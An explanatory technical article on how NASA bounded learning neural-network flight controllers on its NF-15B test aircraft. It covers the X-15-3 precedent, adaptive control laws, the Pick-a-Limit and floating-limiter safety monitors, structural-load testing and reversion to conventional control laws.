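# Bounding learned flight control with command limiters and reversion to conventional control laws

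## Learned flight controllers and NASA's F-15 test aircraft

A learned flight controller is flight-control software that gets some of the numbers it uses to compute commands from training data or from experience in the air. In a conventional controller, all of these numbers come from an engineer's design. From 1999 onwards, NASA flew several learned controllers on a modified F-15 fighter. The most ambitious was a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, that kept learning while the pilot flew and whose output changed the commands going to the tail and ailerons. NASA tested the network's code at length, but no test could cover everything the network might learn, so engineers also used conventional software to limit it. This software capped the network's commands and, if a safety monitor tripped, disengaged the network and returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws.

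A control law is the rule that turns the pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's sensor readings into positions for the control surfaces. In a light aircraft, cables and rods connect the stick directly to those surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer evaluates the control law many times a second and sends the results as electrical signals to the actuators that move the surfaces. NASA's F-15 had no mechanical linkages left, as Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, so the pilot could move the surfaces only through software.

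Most control laws use gains, multipliers that set how strongly a control surface responds to a given error. The right gain changes with flight conditions, so engineers usually work out a separate set for each combination of speed, altitude and configuration, and the computer looks up the set it needs. This method is called gain scheduling. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains its advantage: engineers can test each set separately with well-established methods. An adaptive controller instead changes its own gains, or adds its own corrections, according to how the aircraft is responding. Jacklin argues for adaptive controllers because a schedule covers only the conditions engineers listed beforehand, and nobody can list every way in which a surface may jam or a wing may tear.

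One of NASA's test cases was a jammed stabilator, one of the two all-moving halves of the F-15's tailplane. The stabilators provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control, so if one freezes, pulling the stick produces half the expected pitching moment and an uncommanded roll. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that when the left stabilator froze four degrees off its trimmed position, the right stabilator moved a further three degrees to hold the nose, and each aileron moved more than five and a half degrees to hold the wings level.

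Bomben and colleagues write that crews have landed severely damaged aircraft through great skill and luck, and that an adaptive system might reduce how much of both they need. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a fact sheet from early in the project, made a stronger claim, calling a fixed control system "virtually worthless" after a major failure. That was an overstatement, since the project's pilots later flew with a frozen stabilator and no help from learning.

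### The loss of X-15-3

Adaptive flight control had a bad precedent in the X-15, a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. The third one built, X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller from Minneapolis Honeywell, the MH-96. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, the MH-96's designers wanted the gains as high as stability allowed throughout the flight. A gain computer therefore measured the part of the controller's output that oscillated at around 0.5 hertz, where instability would show. It lowered the gains when this oscillation was larger than a fixed threshold and raised them when it was smaller. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 as good as or better than the other two X-15s, which had fixed gains.

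On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off heading, turned until it was descending at right angles to its flight path, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but with a good chance of recovery, according to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*. Then the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The control surfaces swung to the ends of their travel as fast as their actuators could drive them, the gain changer failed to adjust to the thickening air, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

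Later analyses have shifted the blame for the accident. The accident board concluded that Adams had let the heading drift through distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, that an electrical disturbance had added to his workload, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) re-examined the accident for NASA in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. In a summary of that work, NASA (2015) put the electrical fault first, saying that the motor of a newly fitted experiment had arced in the thin air and disturbed the avionics. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments. They faulted managers for not testing the equipment and ground controllers for continuing the flight after clear signs of malfunction.

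None of this rules out the controller as a cause. Barshi and colleagues attribute the loads that destroyed the aircraft to the limit cycle, and the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the sequence in simulation by assuming that the disturbance reduced one surface's effectiveness by 80%. Because that figure is assumed and their simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never came out of its spin, I think the simulation shows only a possible route to the crash.

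Procedure required Adams to disengage the MH-96 when he took direct control of the aircraft's thrusters, but he apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues judge that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. This finding bears directly on the later F-15 work because the remedy was available but depended on an overloaded pilot remembering it.

When Dennehy and colleagues wrote, X-15-3 was still the only vehicle with an adaptive flight control system to have crashed with the loss of its crew. According to Dydek and colleagues, researchers turned from about 1970 towards controllers they could prove were stable. This caution was still evident in 2013, when NASA engineers re-examined the X-15 accident while testing an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System rocket on an F/A-18.

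### Networks that learned before flight, and in it

The Intelligent Flight Control System project ran at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California. It used an NF-15B, tail number 837, a heavily modified preproduction F-15 with two extra surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. The aircraft was unstable with the canards fixed, so software had to move them continually with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The team could therefore also simulate damage by changing the gain on the canards to make the aircraft less stable.

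The first network flew in 1999. Engineers had trained it beforehand on wind-tunnel data, and it did not learn in flight. It supplied stability and control derivatives, which measure how much the force or turning moment on the aircraft changes when the aircraft's angle or a surface's position changes. For a given speed, attitude and set of surface positions, it always returned the same derivatives, much like a lookup table, and a separate controller used them to compute its gains. According to Tech Briefs, the network's output at first went only to the instruments. When it later fed the controller, the pilot could switch quickly back to the conventional mode.

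A fixed neural network is easier to test than a learning one, but it can still be wrong. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that engineers trained the F-15's fixed network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed the mistake until after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. When the project restarted in 2001, the team deliberately kept the faulty network to see whether a learning system could find the error.

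In the summer of 2003, the F-15 team added an algorithm that estimated the derivatives in flight and a second network that learned the differences. The estimates changed one important pitch derivative by more than 50%. The aircraft recorded the learning network's output and sent it to the ground, but neither the estimates nor that output reached the controller.

In the second generation, flown in 2006, a network learned in flight and its output altered the commands. It did not identify derivatives or determine what had broken. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* calls this approach "direct adaptive" because the system acts to reduce the error between the desired and actual response without identifying its cause.

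### Inside the second-generation controller

The controller began with a reference model, a short equation for how a well-behaved aircraft should answer the stick. For roll, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes give

$$\frac{p_{ref}}{\delta_{lat}}=\frac{K_{lat}}{\tau_r s+1}$$

where $p_{ref}$ is the wanted roll rate, $\delta_{lat}$ the sideways stick movement, $K_{lat}$ a gain, $\tau_r$ a time constant and $s$ the Laplace variable, which stands for a rate of change. If the pilot holds the stick over, the wanted roll rate climbs smoothly to $K_{lat}$ times the stick movement, and covers about 63% of the distance in the first $\tau_r$ seconds.

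Dynamic inversion then converted the desired motion into surface positions. The computer held a simplified model of the aircraft, $\dot{x}=Ax+Bu$, where $x$ is the aircraft's state, $u$ is the surface positions, $A$ describes the aircraft's natural behaviour and $B$ describes the effect of the surfaces. The computer solved this equation for the surface positions that should produce the desired acceleration. A jammed stabilator makes $B$ wrong, because the model still includes the effect of moving a surface that no longer moves.

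To make up for errors in the model, the controller measured the gap $x_e$ between the reference model and the real aircraft and fed back a correction. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, write it as

$$U_{dd}=K_p x_e+K_i\int x_e\,dt+K_d\dot{x}_e$$

The three terms respond to the present error, to its accumulation and to its rate of change. This is conventional error compensation with fixed gains, and it copes with moderate surprises. The network supplied a further correction for the large ones, an adaptive augmentation of the command:

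$$U_{ad}=W^{T}B_a$$

$B_a$ is a list of basis functions built from sensor readings, control commands and constant terms, and $W$ is the list of their weights. Roll, pitch and yaw each had a separate network, which multiplied each basis function by its weight and added up the results. A weight on an error signal has the same effect as changing one of the fixed gains. A weight on a constant retrims the aircraft, and a weight that links one axis to another can cancel the unwanted roll that occurs when the pilot pulls on the stick.

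Learning consisted of changing $W$. The update law, with the damping term in its usual form, is

$$\dot{W}=-G\left(Z B_a+L\,|Z|\,W\right)$$

Here $\dot{W}$ is the rate at which the weights change, $Z$ is a learning signal computed from the tracking error, $G$ is the adaptation gain and $L$ is a damping constant. The first term changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the basis function active at the time, and its minus sign makes the correction oppose the error. The second term pulls the weights back towards zero. If the error and the basis function hold steady, the two terms balance when a weight reaches magnitude $B_a/L$, so a persistent error cannot make the weight grow without limit.

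The computer repeated this every 0.0125 seconds. Engineers also put hard limits on the network's weights and added dead zones, so that the network did not learn from errors below a set threshold. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator and set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw.

The choice of $G$ was a compromise. A damaged aircraft needs fast learning, but Jacklin warns that high adaptation gains often make the tracking error oscillate, and that engineers can usually find the balance only in high-fidelity simulation. Larson and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. But a bounded command may still be large enough to overload an airframe, and the proof doesn't cover malfunctions in the computer running the equations.

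Learning in flight also limits what a ground test can establish. The code stays the same, but the weights are part of the controller, just like gains set by an engineer, and their values depend on errors during the flight. Larson and colleagues ran the same check-cases through the design model, the code generated from it and the flight hardware, and compared the results. This can confirm that the learning rule is computed correctly, but not which weights it will produce in flight.

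In one piloted simulator test with no failure inserted, four of the yaw weights grew throughout. They stayed much smaller than one and caused only a slight disturbance when the network disengaged. Pilots' habits may also affect what the network learns. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes noticed that pilots flying with a frozen stabilator had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally.

### Where the software ran

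The F-15 had a quadruplex flight control system, with four parallel channels that could be compared with one another. According to Bomben and colleagues, each channel contained three processors. Two managed the redundancy and ran the baseline control laws, the conventional ones already verified for the aircraft. The third ran the research control laws, including the dynamic inversion.

The network ran on a separate, more powerful computer called the Airborne Research Test System. This computer was single-string, meaning the aircraft carried no redundant copy to check it against. Larson and colleagues explain that this design kept the hardware and software simpler but increased the risk. They judged that the worst likely failure was a hardover, a rapid and sustained command that drives a control surface towards its stop.

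The safety monitors therefore ran in the flight control computers, separate from the research computer that ran the network. One monitor, the floating limiter, kept a moving window around the network's command. The research computer could send a bad command, but it had no control over the software that accepted or rejected it.

### Clearing one aircraft and certifying a type

Civil aviation grades software by what could happen if it fails. The main guidance is DO-178B, which the US standards association RTCA published in 1992, and its 2011 successor, DO-178C, which kept the same five design assurance levels. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as the control laws of a fly-by-wire airliner. Levels B, C and D cover software whose failure could be hazardous, major or minor, respectively, and Level E covers software whose failure would not affect safety. At stricter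 levels, the developer must produce more evidence about requirements, code and tests, and someone independent must check more of it.

DO-178B does not forbid learning controllers. Jacklin reviewed 25 of its guideline topics and marked six as harder for adaptive systems, including defining requirements and writing test cases. Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy all of them. Jacklin replied that developers could certainly write the documents, but that DO-178B provides no way to measure whether they are adequate, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no earlier case to judge them by. As of 2008, the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, still covered certification gaps under a separate heading.

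To fly the F-15, NASA needed flight clearance for a research aircraft rather than a type certificate. Such a clearance covers one airframe and a set of planned tests, whereas a type certificate covers every aircraft built to a design, flown by ordinary crews for decades. The F-15 team cleared its research controller for flight between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below Mach 0.95, and gave up on supersonic flight because it lacked the resources. Project test pilots flew the aircraft while a control room watched the data and confirmed each switch selection.

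Within those limits, NASA could accept known faults. In ground simulation, pilots found places where the cockpit interface did not match its specification, and the project tolerated them to save the cost of correcting the software. Larson and colleagues also left some minor discrepancies in the network's software unfixed and wrote procedures to work around them.

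## Limiting what the network could command

The main danger in flying the network was a hardover command from the single-string research computer. Larson and colleagues feared that it would overload the airframe and accelerate the aircraft violently.

When the network disengaged for any reason, the pilots would accept a jolt of no more than 0.5 g sideways and 2 g along the aircraft's vertical axis, measured from trimmed flight. An aircraft flying level at 1 g, which a person feels as normal weight, could therefore briefly reach 3 g.

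The limiters had to restrict three neural network outputs, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe each as an angular acceleration in degrees per second squared (deg/s²), which the research control laws added to their own command for that axis. Dynamic inversion would convert a false command for nose-up acceleration into a large tail movement, just as it would a correct one.

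A low fixed cap on the network's commands would have removed the danger but also most of the network's usefulness. With a stabilator frozen four degrees from trim, the aircraft needs a large correction for as long as the surface stays frozen. Bomben and colleagues therefore needed a limiter that passed large commands after a large failure but stopped a sudden false command. The caps on the network's weights also restricted its output, but they were set in the research computer's configuration files, so a fault in that computer could bypass them.

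### Pick-a-Limit

One safety monitor, called Pick-a-Limit, watched the aircraft. The pilot chose a number from 0 to 15 on a cockpit display: 0 to 7 selected a narrow flight envelope, and 8 to 15 a wide one. If any monitored quantity left the chosen envelope, the flight control computers disengaged the network and returned to the baseline control laws. Some of the limits were:

| Quantity | Narrow envelope (0–7) | Wide envelope (8–15) |
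|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Sideslip angle | ±5° | ±5° |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
| Pitch rate | ±45°/s | ±60°/s |
| Roll rate | ±75°/s | ±300°/s |
| Normal (vertical-axis) acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Lateral acceleration | ±0.5 g | ±1 g |

The monitor also checked speed, altitude, stick and pedal positions, the throttle, and switches such as the one that indicates weight on the wheels. Some limits in the wide envelope were very loose. The bank limit, for example, was ±180°, which allows any bank angle, including upside-down flight.

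The team tested the monitor in simulation by making the network's pitch command jump nose-up and stay there. Pick-a-Limit disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft went on to about 10.5 g. (Larson and colleagues list the wide envelope's limit as 5 g, not 6, but the peak was far beyond either.)

They attribute the overshoot to the aircraft's momentum. The wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, which grows only after the tail has started the aircraft rotating, so the nose is already swinging upwards by the time the acceleration reaches a threshold. It keeps swinging after the false command ends, until the tail has moved far enough the other way to stop it.

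A lower threshold would have caught the rotation earlier and reduced the overshoot. But holding the peak to 3 g would have required a threshold below 3 g, and the monitor would then have disengaged the network during the 3 g and 4 g turns in the test programme.

In a simulated roll hardover, Pick-a-Limit never tripped because the lateral acceleration never reached its limit. The wide envelope allowed 1 g of lateral acceleration, twice what the pilots would accept, so a disturbance could break the pilots' rule without leaving the envelope. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

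The team also tried to monitor structural loads directly, using a McDonnell Douglas computer model that predicted 45 component loads at 20 places on the airframe. Engineers tried to put the model in the flight control processor as a safety monitor, but it needed more memory than the processor had. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would have been unsuitable anyway, because engineers adjusted its limits to match measured loads as the flights proceeded. If the model had been onboard, each adjustment would have required changing and retesting flight-critical software. Engineers instead used it to predict loads before each flight and to monitor them from the control room.

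### West Virginia University's monitor

Between March 2003 and February 2004, a team at West Virginia University designed a broader monitor for the project. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, divided the situations that should stop a test into nine categories. Six of them called for a simple yes or no:

- a failure in the aircraft's own systems, such as its sensors, engines or electrical supply
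- a failure reported by the research computer
- flight outside the permitted speeds and altitudes
- excessive acceleration, angular rate, angle of attack or sideslip
- an unsuitable configuration, such as low fuel or a badly placed centre of gravity
- a failure of the data bus, the link that carries signals between the computers

The other three were poor tracking of the commanded roll, pitch and yaw rates, excessive movement of the control surfaces, and excessive activity in the network. These have no obvious fixed limit. A control surface that moves a lot may show that the controller is unstable, or only that the pilot is manoeuvring hard. Napolitano and colleagues therefore calculated the bounds from each signal's recent behaviour:

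$$\text{caution bounds}=\bar{x}\pm\left(b_c\,\sigma(x)+\text{bias}\right)$$

$$\text{failure bounds}=\bar{x}\pm\left(b_f\,\sigma(x)+\text{bias}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the signal's running average and $\sigma(x)$ is its standard deviation. The factors $b_c$ and $b_f$ set how many standard deviations the signal may move from its average before the monitor raises a caution or declares a failure. The bias is a fixed allowance that keeps the bounds apart when the signal is steady. For example, a signal with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has bounds of −0.5 and 4.5 if the factor is 3 and the bias is 1. The monitor applied similar bounds to the signal's rate of change.

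The monitor raised an alarm only when a signal crossed its bounds a set number of times within a set period, so that noise would not cause false alarms. It also widened the bounds for a short time after a simulated failure began, because the surfaces and the network then move sharply even when everything is working.

Crossing a caution bound raised a yellow flag. The research control laws could keep running, but the pilot could not start a simulated failure, and the monitor cancelled any failure in progress. Crossing a failure bound raised a red flag and returned the aircraft to its baseline control laws.

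Bounds calculated from a signal's own history can become too wide or too narrow. An oscillation that builds up slowly raises the standard deviation, which widens the bounds meant to catch it. After a quiet spell the bounds are narrow, and an ordinary manoeuvre may cross them.

In one of the team's simulations, the simulated pilot's demanding inputs tripped the monitor. No failure was present for the first 70 seconds, but the research control laws engaged at 15, 30 and 50 seconds, and each time the monitor disengaged them because the control surfaces were too active. Napolitano and colleagues reported that the monitor had performed as expected. For a test pilot trying to assess the network, though, these would be nuisance disengagements, because nothing dangerous was happening.

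#### From 36 signals to six

The first design used 36 candidate signals, made up of 18 quantities and the rate of change of each. Nine of the quantities described the tracking error, which is the gap between the commanded and actual rotation. They were the error, its mean and its standard deviation on each of three axes. The other nine described the network. They were its output, the sum of its weights and the sum of the changes to its weights on each axis.

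In extensive simulations, Napolitano and colleagues found that none of the bounds was redundant, because any one could be the first to reveal a problem. In one control-surface failure, the network's output crossed its bounds but the sum of its weights did not, and in another the reverse happened.

They nevertheless cut the list to six signals, the tracking error and the network's output on each axis. After discussions with NASA, they wanted a simpler monitor that would be easier to validate. They argued that abnormal situations would still show up in these six signals, and that tighter settings could recover some of the lost detection speed but would cause more false alarms. Their simulations suggest that the cut did weaken detection, since a warning sign had appeared in the network's weights but not in its output.

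It was accepted because engineers had to be able to test the monitor more thoroughly than the network. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* reports that the onboard monitor software was nearly complete by the design review in September 2004. Larson and colleagues describe a limiter on the aircraft that acted on the network's roll, pitch and yaw commands.

### The floating limiter

Napolitano and colleagues used the name "floating limiter" both for their statistical bounds and for the simpler device that replaced them. The simpler device uses no averages or standard deviations. Hardovers and proper corrections may both be large, but the device relies on hardovers arriving suddenly, whereas the correction that retrims a damaged aircraft can build up slowly.

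The limiter surrounds each network command with a window, which has an upper bound $UB$ and a lower bound $LB$. At each time step $n$, it calculates

$$UB(n)=\min\left\{\,s(n)+\Delta,\;\;UB(n-1)+R_d\,[t(n)-t(n-1)]\,\right\}$$

$$LB(n)=\max\left\{\,s(n)-\Delta,\;\;LB(n-1)-R_d\,[t(n)-t(n-1)]\,\right\}$$

where $s(n)$ is the command, $t(n)$ the time, $\Delta$ the distance from the centre of the window to either edge, and $R_d$ the drift rate, the fastest that a bound may move outwards. Napolitano and colleagues print $UB(n-1)$ in the second formula as well. That appears to be a slip, since it would tie the lower bound to the previous upper one, and the version here corrects it to $LB(n-1)$.

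If the command is steady, the first term in each formula applies and the window sits centred on it. If the command rises, the upper bound can follow only at the drift rate. What happens next depends on how fast the command moves and for how long:

1. **Inside the window.** The command passes through unchanged, however fast it moves. The network can make quick, small corrections at the full speed of the actuators.
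2. **Slow movement in one direction.** The window drifts along with the command. Over several seconds the network can build up the large, lasting correction that a frozen surface requires.
3. **Fast movement in one direction.** The command catches up with the edge of the window. The limiter then clamps it, passing on the value of the bound in place of the value that the network sent.
4. **Learning stops.** As soon as clamping begins, the flight control computers send the network a signal to stop learning.
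5. **The persistence counter runs.** The counter measures how long the command stays against the bound. If the command moves back inside the window in time, the counter returns to zero. If it stays, the limiter disengages the network and the baseline control laws take over.

The limiter clamps excessive commands immediately, without waiting for the counter. It can therefore tolerate a brief excursion without disengaging the network, while keeping the excess from reaching the control surfaces.

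When the limiter clamps the output, the tracking error may persist because the network's full correction no longer gets through. Without the signal to stop learning, the network would respond by enlarging its weights and requesting an output even further past the limit. A faulty research computer might ignore the signal, but the clamp and the counter ran in the flight control computers and would still work.

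Alongside the window, a range limit capped the command's absolute size. Without it, a false command could grow indefinitely if it grew slowly enough for the window to keep up. On the F-15, crossing the range limit immediately disengaged the network.

The printed formulas differ in one respect from the F-15 team's description of the limiter. The formulas limit only the outward movement of a bound, so when the command rises, the lower bound can follow it immediately. Larson and colleagues describe a window that drifts slowly as a whole. The two versions give different results for a fast reversal but the same result for a hardover that starts from the centre of the window.

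The limiter also restricted the pilot, who, according to Larson and colleagues, had to pull the stick back no faster than the window could drift. The pitch command was one of the network's inputs, so an abrupt pull could make the network's output jump much as a fault would. Larson and colleagues considered the restriction a reasonable compromise because pilots could still fly normal manoeuvres such as wind-up turns, which are tightened steadily to build up g.

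Napolitano and colleagues tested the simpler scheme in a 20-second simulation, with settings chosen only to illustrate how it worked. They froze the right stabilator four degrees from its trimmed position at 7 seconds and released it at 15 seconds. The network's roll command crossed its upper bound at 15.275 seconds, and the flag for reversion came on at 15.4 seconds. The command probably crossed the bound because the network was still correcting for a frozen stabilator after it had been released.

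### Three settings around a simulated failure

The window needed different drift rates at different stages of a test. When the network first engages on a healthy aircraft, it has little to correct, so the window can be almost stationary. When a surface freezes, the network has to build up a correction quickly. Once the aircraft has settled, the network still needs room to adjust as the pilot manoeuvres.

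Larson and colleagues therefore gave the limiter three regions: an initial one before the failure, a transition lasting three seconds, and a final one for the rest of the test. They tuned the settings in the simulator to meet the pilots' limits of 0.5 g and 2 g and to keep structural loads below 80% of design limit load, the greatest load that the airframe's designers expect it to meet in service. The published settings include:

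| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window, $\Delta$ (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Initial drift rate (deg/s³) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Transition drift rate, stabilator frozen at trim (deg/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Final drift rate, stabilator frozen at trim (deg/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Final drift rate, stabilator frozen at −4° from trim (deg/s³) | 550 | 60 | 0.09 |
| Range limit (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
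| Persistence time (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The commands are accelerations in deg/s², so their rate of change is in deg/s³. The initial pitch window could drift at only 1 deg/s³, compared with 90 deg/s³ in the final region. For canard failures, the team used much lower pitch drift rates of 1 or 20 deg/s³, depending on the set.

These settings depended on which failure the pilot had selected in the cockpit. Because the flight control computers created the failure, the limiter could use its type, size and starting time. It would not have this information after a real jam or wing damage. A limiter for everyday use would need either a single group of settings that worked for every failure or a reliable way to identify the failure first. Having to identify the failure would remove part of the network's appeal, which was that it could respond to damage without a diagnosis.

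Finding the settings also took considerable engineering judgement, as it still often does in flight control. In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, presented in May 2026, Antonakis and Kraïem write that engineers define limits from test data and then tune the protections by hand, which is laborious and expensive.

### How much of a hardover could get through

The published settings can be used to estimate what the limiter would let past. In the final region, with the stabilator frozen at trim and the window centred on zero, if the network's pitch-axis command suddenly jumped to 250 deg/s² and stayed there, it would not trip the range limit of 300 deg/s².

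The command immediately meets the upper edge of the window, at 52 deg/s². The limiter clamps it there and the persistence counter starts. While the counter runs, the upper bound drifts outwards at 90 deg/s³. After 0.10 seconds, when the counter reaches its limit, the largest command that has passed is

$$52+90\times0.10=61\ \text{deg/s}^2$$

That is about a fifth of the range limit and a quarter of what the network sent. The duration matters as much as the size. If the aircraft followed the clamped command perfectly, the pitch rate it would gain in that tenth of a second is

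$$52\times0.10+\tfrac{1}{2}\times90\times0.10^2\approx5.7\ \text{deg/s}$$

and its nose would rise by about 0.3 degrees. The baseline control laws would then have to stop a rotation of less than 6 degrees per second. Pick-a-Limit, in its wide envelope, did not act on pitch rate until it reached 60.

The figure of 61 deg/s² depends on where the window starts. If the network is already commanding a genuine correction of 100 deg/s², the window is centred there, and a hardover in the same direction could reach about 161 deg/s². Because the limiter restricts only sudden changes, the range limit is needed to restrict the total command.

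The roll settings were much looser. With a window of 200 deg/s², a final drift rate of 500 deg/s³ and a persistence time of 0.25 seconds, the same calculation gives a maximum of 325 deg/s². An aircraft that followed this command perfectly would be rolling at about 66 degrees per second when the network disengaged. A real aircraft would respond less because the air resists the roll and the actuators take time to move. The pilots' requirement also concerned acceleration rather than roll rate, and a pilot sitting close to the roll axis feels little sideways acceleration from the roll.

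A false command that grows steadily is harder to guard against than one that jumps. In the final pitch region, a command climbing at just under 90 deg/s³ would go from zero to the range limit in a little over three seconds without ever reaching the edge of the window. The controller's ordinary error feedback and the pilot would both oppose it. If the aircraft did follow the command, it would exceed Pick-a-Limit's wide pitch-rate limit after about 1.2 seconds, but protection would then depend on a monitor that had already reacted too late to a hardover. Larson and colleagues describe loads tests with hardovers, the failure they considered most likely to be the worst, but report none with a steadily growing command.

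### Testing the limiter against structural loads

To check the limiter, the team ran large batches of simulations that included the structural loads model. They used three demanding manoeuvres: complete rolls with the stick halfway over, wind-up turns to 4 g, and roll reversals at 3 g. They repeated each manoeuvre with a single hardover, inserted half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. Timing matters because a false command does more harm when the aircraft is already pulling hard or rolling.

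The team checked the load at every station in the model against a cutoff of 80% of design limit load. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller. If a hardover took the load at any station above 80%, the team did not fly that test condition unless further analysis cleared it.

Two simulated cases show how much difference the limiter made. Both began in level flight at 1 g, with a hardover at 15 seconds:

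| Simulated failure | Limiter | Peak normal acceleration | Peak lateral acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard gain changed to −0.5 | On | about 2.5 g | under 0.25 g |
| Canard gain changed to −0.5 | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| Left stabilator frozen at trim | On | about 2.5 g | under 0.25 g |
| Left stabilator frozen at trim | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g |

With the limiter on, both cases met the pilots' requirement, since 2.5 g is 1.5 g above level flight. Loads on the forward fuselage stayed well below the cutoff. With the limiter off, they rose to more than 200% of design limit load in the canard case and more than 150% in the stabilator case. The floating limiter also held the aircraft to about 2.3 g in the earlier simulation in which Pick-a-Limit had let it reach 10.5 g.

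These results are strong evidence that an aircraft in level flight is protected. They are weaker evidence for the harder manoeuvres, for which Larson and colleagues describe the test procedure but report no peak accelerations. The researchers write cautiously that the limiter would disengage the network "hopefully before the loads exceeded 80%". All the results also depend on the simulator, although its predictions of the aircraft's motion matched flight data well in a test with a frozen stabilator.

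#### When the limiter disengaged too readily

In a few simulations, Larson and colleagues found the limiter "too efficient" because it disengaged the network within a few time steps of engagement or partway through the manoeuvre. This usually happened on the pitch axis with the largest stabilator and canard failures, when the network would have the most to do.

Part of the trouble came from the batch simulations' preprogrammed stick movements, which did not change when the aircraft responded badly, whereas a pilot would have eased off or corrected. The team therefore repeated the difficult cases with stick movements recorded from pilots, who could compensate for the reduced stability and the tendency to oscillate. They did the same for some conditions that had exceeded the 80% cutoff, where the programmed inputs seemed to be part of the cause. If the new runs stayed at or below 80%, the team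 flew the condition.

This made the tests more realistic, but it also made the results depend on how the pilot flew in the recordings. A pass shows that the loads stay acceptable when a pilot flies in roughly the same way. It gives less assurance about a pilot who is startled or handles the stick more abruptly. Assuming that pilots would fly much as they had in the recordings was reasonable for a small group of test pilots who had rehearsed each failure in the simulator.

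Bomben and colleagues report that in the 2006 flights, the limiter caused no nuisance disengagements when pilots flew normally, but it disengaged the system a few times when they flew aggressively. The team had used a stricter planning limit for the 2006 flights, choosing only conditions where the model predicted a worst-case load within 70% of design limit load. Measured loads mostly stayed below that level, though aileron loads exceeded it a few times, reaching 84%.

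A wrong prediction posed little risk to the ailerons because their structure was stronger than the actuators that moved them. Too much load would overpower the actuator, and the surface would deflect less without being damaged. The stabilators lacked this protection and could suffer structural damage if pushed to their limit.

### The limiter on later aircraft

NASA used the floating limiter again on its next adaptive-control aircraft, an F-18 that completed its research flights in January 2011. *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, by Pavlock, Larson and Less, describes two defences against a hardover. The floating limiter restricted how quickly a command could change. The team also restricted the research system to a range of flight conditions called the Class B envelope, where, according to the team's analysis, even a full hardover could not exceed the aircraft's load limits.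 Software disengaged the system automatically if the aircraft left this envelope.

The F-18 team put the limiter in the aircraft's two research computers, whereas the F-15's limiter had run in the flight control computers. A fault in the research computers might therefore have affected both the limiter and the adaptive controller. The Class B envelope compensated for this by keeping the loads acceptable even if the limiter did nothing. However, the team could test adaptive control only where a hardover would not harm the structure, and Pavlock and colleagues chose gentler tracking turns, at 2 g, partly because they fitted inside the envelope.

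*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a different way to limit commands. Its system, Guardrails, smoothly blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, so the pilot keeps partial control as the aircraft approaches a limit. It uses control barrier functions, mathematical conditions that keep an aircraft's state inside a chosen safe region. Guardrails flew on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used for testing autonomy software, between 9 and 20 September 2024. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to exceed the limits.

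The F-15's floating limiter was cruder. It passed a command, clamped it, or disengaged the network, regardless of how close the aircraft was to danger. This simplicity was an advantage for work on damaged aircraft, because a barrier function needs a model to predict how the aircraft will respond, and damage can make that model wrong. The floating limiter used only the network's command and a few constants, although the team had relied on a model of the aircraft to choose those constants.

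## Reverting to conventional control laws

The F-15 had to be able to revert to its baseline control laws at any moment, including halfway through a hard turn. The project called this reversion a downmode.

### What could start a reversion

The pilot, a safety monitor or a detected fault could each start a reversion. Larson and colleagues write that any problem with the network would return the aircraft to its conventional control laws. Before flight, they inserted system faults in the simulator to check the response, and judged all the results acceptable.

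The pilot had three ways to disengage. Engaging was deliberately slower. According to Bomben and colleagues, it could take 14 switch and button presses. Larson and colleagues reproduce a log in which 55 seconds pass between the flight computer's request to engage and the network's last change of mode.

If the aircraft left its Pick-a-Limit envelope, the control room display showed the exceeded limit in red until the pilot cycled the mode switch. The F-15's adaptive system could disengage even if the pilot did not notice the problem or remember the remedy, whereas Adams had to do both in the X-15.

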